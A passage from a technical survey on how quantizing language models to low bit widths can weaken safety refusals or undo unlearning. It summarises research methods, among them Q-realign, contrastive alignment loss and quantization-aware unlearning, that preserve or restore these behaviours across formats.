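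The prompts in the table's experiment were harmless, which suggests that a repair can restore refusals without using harmful requests. But the result still depends on the data. When Chen and colleagues used a few examples designed to make the model comply, the rate of harmful answers remained more than 13 percentage points above the original, even with Q-resafe.

A developer who does not want to train the model at all can instead keep the safety-critical weights in 16 bits and round the rest to 4. In tests, this nearly restored the original model's safety. But if the default 60 percent of weights stayed in 16 bits, the model would average about 11 bits per weight and lose most of the memory savings.

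In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) use quantization to repair a model whose refusals have already weakened during fine-tuning. They first train a simple classifier for each layer of the original model to separate its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then round the fine-tuned model to 8 bits, adjusting the scales and clipping limits to keep each layer's output the same on harmless prompts and to move the activations on harmful prompts to the side that the classifier associates with harm, where the original model tends to refuse.

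Across fine-tuning datasets with 0 to 20 percent harmful examples, the average harmful score of Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 37.3 to 7.6 percent, while average task accuracy fell only from 47.9 to 47.2 percent. The repair restored much of the behaviour by choosing the rounding parameters, without retraining the weights. It took 1.4 GPU hours and 7 GB of memory, or about 40 minutes on a consumer graphics card. But the main comparison left the competing methods in floating point, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters. The result is also weak evidence about 4-bit rounding, where the errors are much larger.

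Both repairs target a known behaviour and measure it with harmful prompts, so neither would show whether rounding had changed the model's honesty or its readiness to admit uncertainty. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) take a broader approach in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*. Their loss pulls the 4-bit model's outputs toward those of the instruction-tuned model and pushes them away from those of the pretrained base. It needs no safety data, and they report safer 4-bit models in the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Like Delta-Aware Quantization, the Tencent method that chooses scales by their effect on the weight delta, it uses the base model to identify what post-training added. It could in principle protect any behaviour that differs between the two models on the calibration text, but pushing away from the base could also exaggerate those differences.

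### Forgetting that survives 4-bit rounding

Work on unlearning tests more directly whether developers can design a small change to survive rounding. Abitante and colleagues trained LoRA adapters in all the linear layers of Llama-2-7B at learning rates of up to 0.0007, with a scaling factor to enlarge their effect further. They merged the adapters into the weights before rounding the model to 4 bits, so the rounding applied to the changes too.

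The best result came from gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model. On the Harry Potter novels, the 4-bit model trained with adapters scored 0.1 on verbatim recall and 0 on knowledge of the forgotten text, compared with 0 and 23.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. The adapter version also kept more of the knowledge it was supposed to retain, scoring 50.3 compared with 44.1.

Other combinations involved a trade-off. With NPO and continued training on the retain set, adapters raised retained knowledge at 4 bits from 50.2 to 58.1 on the novels and halved verbatim recall. On the news articles, the same combination led to less forgetting, with verbatim recall of 37.8 compared with 23.9 for ordinary fine-tuning. The team does not report the training time. Their ordinary fine-tuning runs hardly recovered forgotten text at 4 bits, so most of the benefit came from better forgetting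 or better retained knowledge rather than from preventing that recovery.

Wang and colleagues instead train the model so that its loss on the forgotten text changes little when the weights change slightly. The model then still forgets the text after its weights are rounded. They report that some 4-bit models forgot better than their full-precision versions.

Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, apply quantization-aware training to unlearning, using straight-through gradients for 4-bit integer rounding. They tested seven methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and none combined strong forgetting, high accuracy on other material and robustness to 4-bit rounding. When they tuned for robustness, accuracy on the material to be retained collapsed abruptly, and further tuning did not restore it. Unlearning may be harder than most preference tuning, but these results show that making a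 change survive rounding can reduce accuracy on other material.

### Serving the model in another format

Quantization-aware training prepares a model for one set of rounding boundaries. In the earlier example, training may leave the master weight just below 0.0175, where it rounds to 0.015. A format with different grid values could round it differently and reverse the change. The developer should therefore export the rounded weights used in training rather than round the master weights again for a new format. Gao and Gao's programming run failed in a similar way when they converted its master weights to FP16 instead of BF16.

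Low-precision activations can cause the same problem even if the weights stay identical. Xu and colleagues distilled a copy of Qwen3.5-9B on programming examples. That copy averaged 56.2 percent on three tests when served with 16-bit activations but 49.8 percent with 4-bit activations. In MXFP4, models served with 4-bit activations averaged 57.8 percent on eight tests after training with 16-bit activations and 66.0 percent after training with 4-bit activations. NVFP4 was less sensitive to the mismatch, so matching training and serving exactly matters more in some formats than in others.

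Some conversions do preserve the weights. DeepSeek released the experts of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in MXFP4, and NVIDIA offers an NVFP4 version of the model. Both formats use the same 4-bit codes, so the conversion copies the codes and rewrites only the block scales. NVIDIA still has to calibrate a new scale for the activations, so the converted model's answers may differ from the original's.

Other conversions round the weights again. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026), which describes a compression method for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, decodes the expert weights of MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and rounds them to a different 4-bit format. The converted model did better than the released one on three of four tasks, which suggests that a second rounding does not always damage general ability. However, none of the tasks tested refusals.

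A developer who expects several formats can train one model for all of them at once. *WinQ* (2026) reports training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits together, with added noise to keep training stable. This took 75 percent less training than separate runs. Perplexity was 1.7 higher and test accuracy 1.6 percent lower than in models trained for a single bit width. Nobody has yet shown that a preference or a refusal taught this way holds at every bit width.
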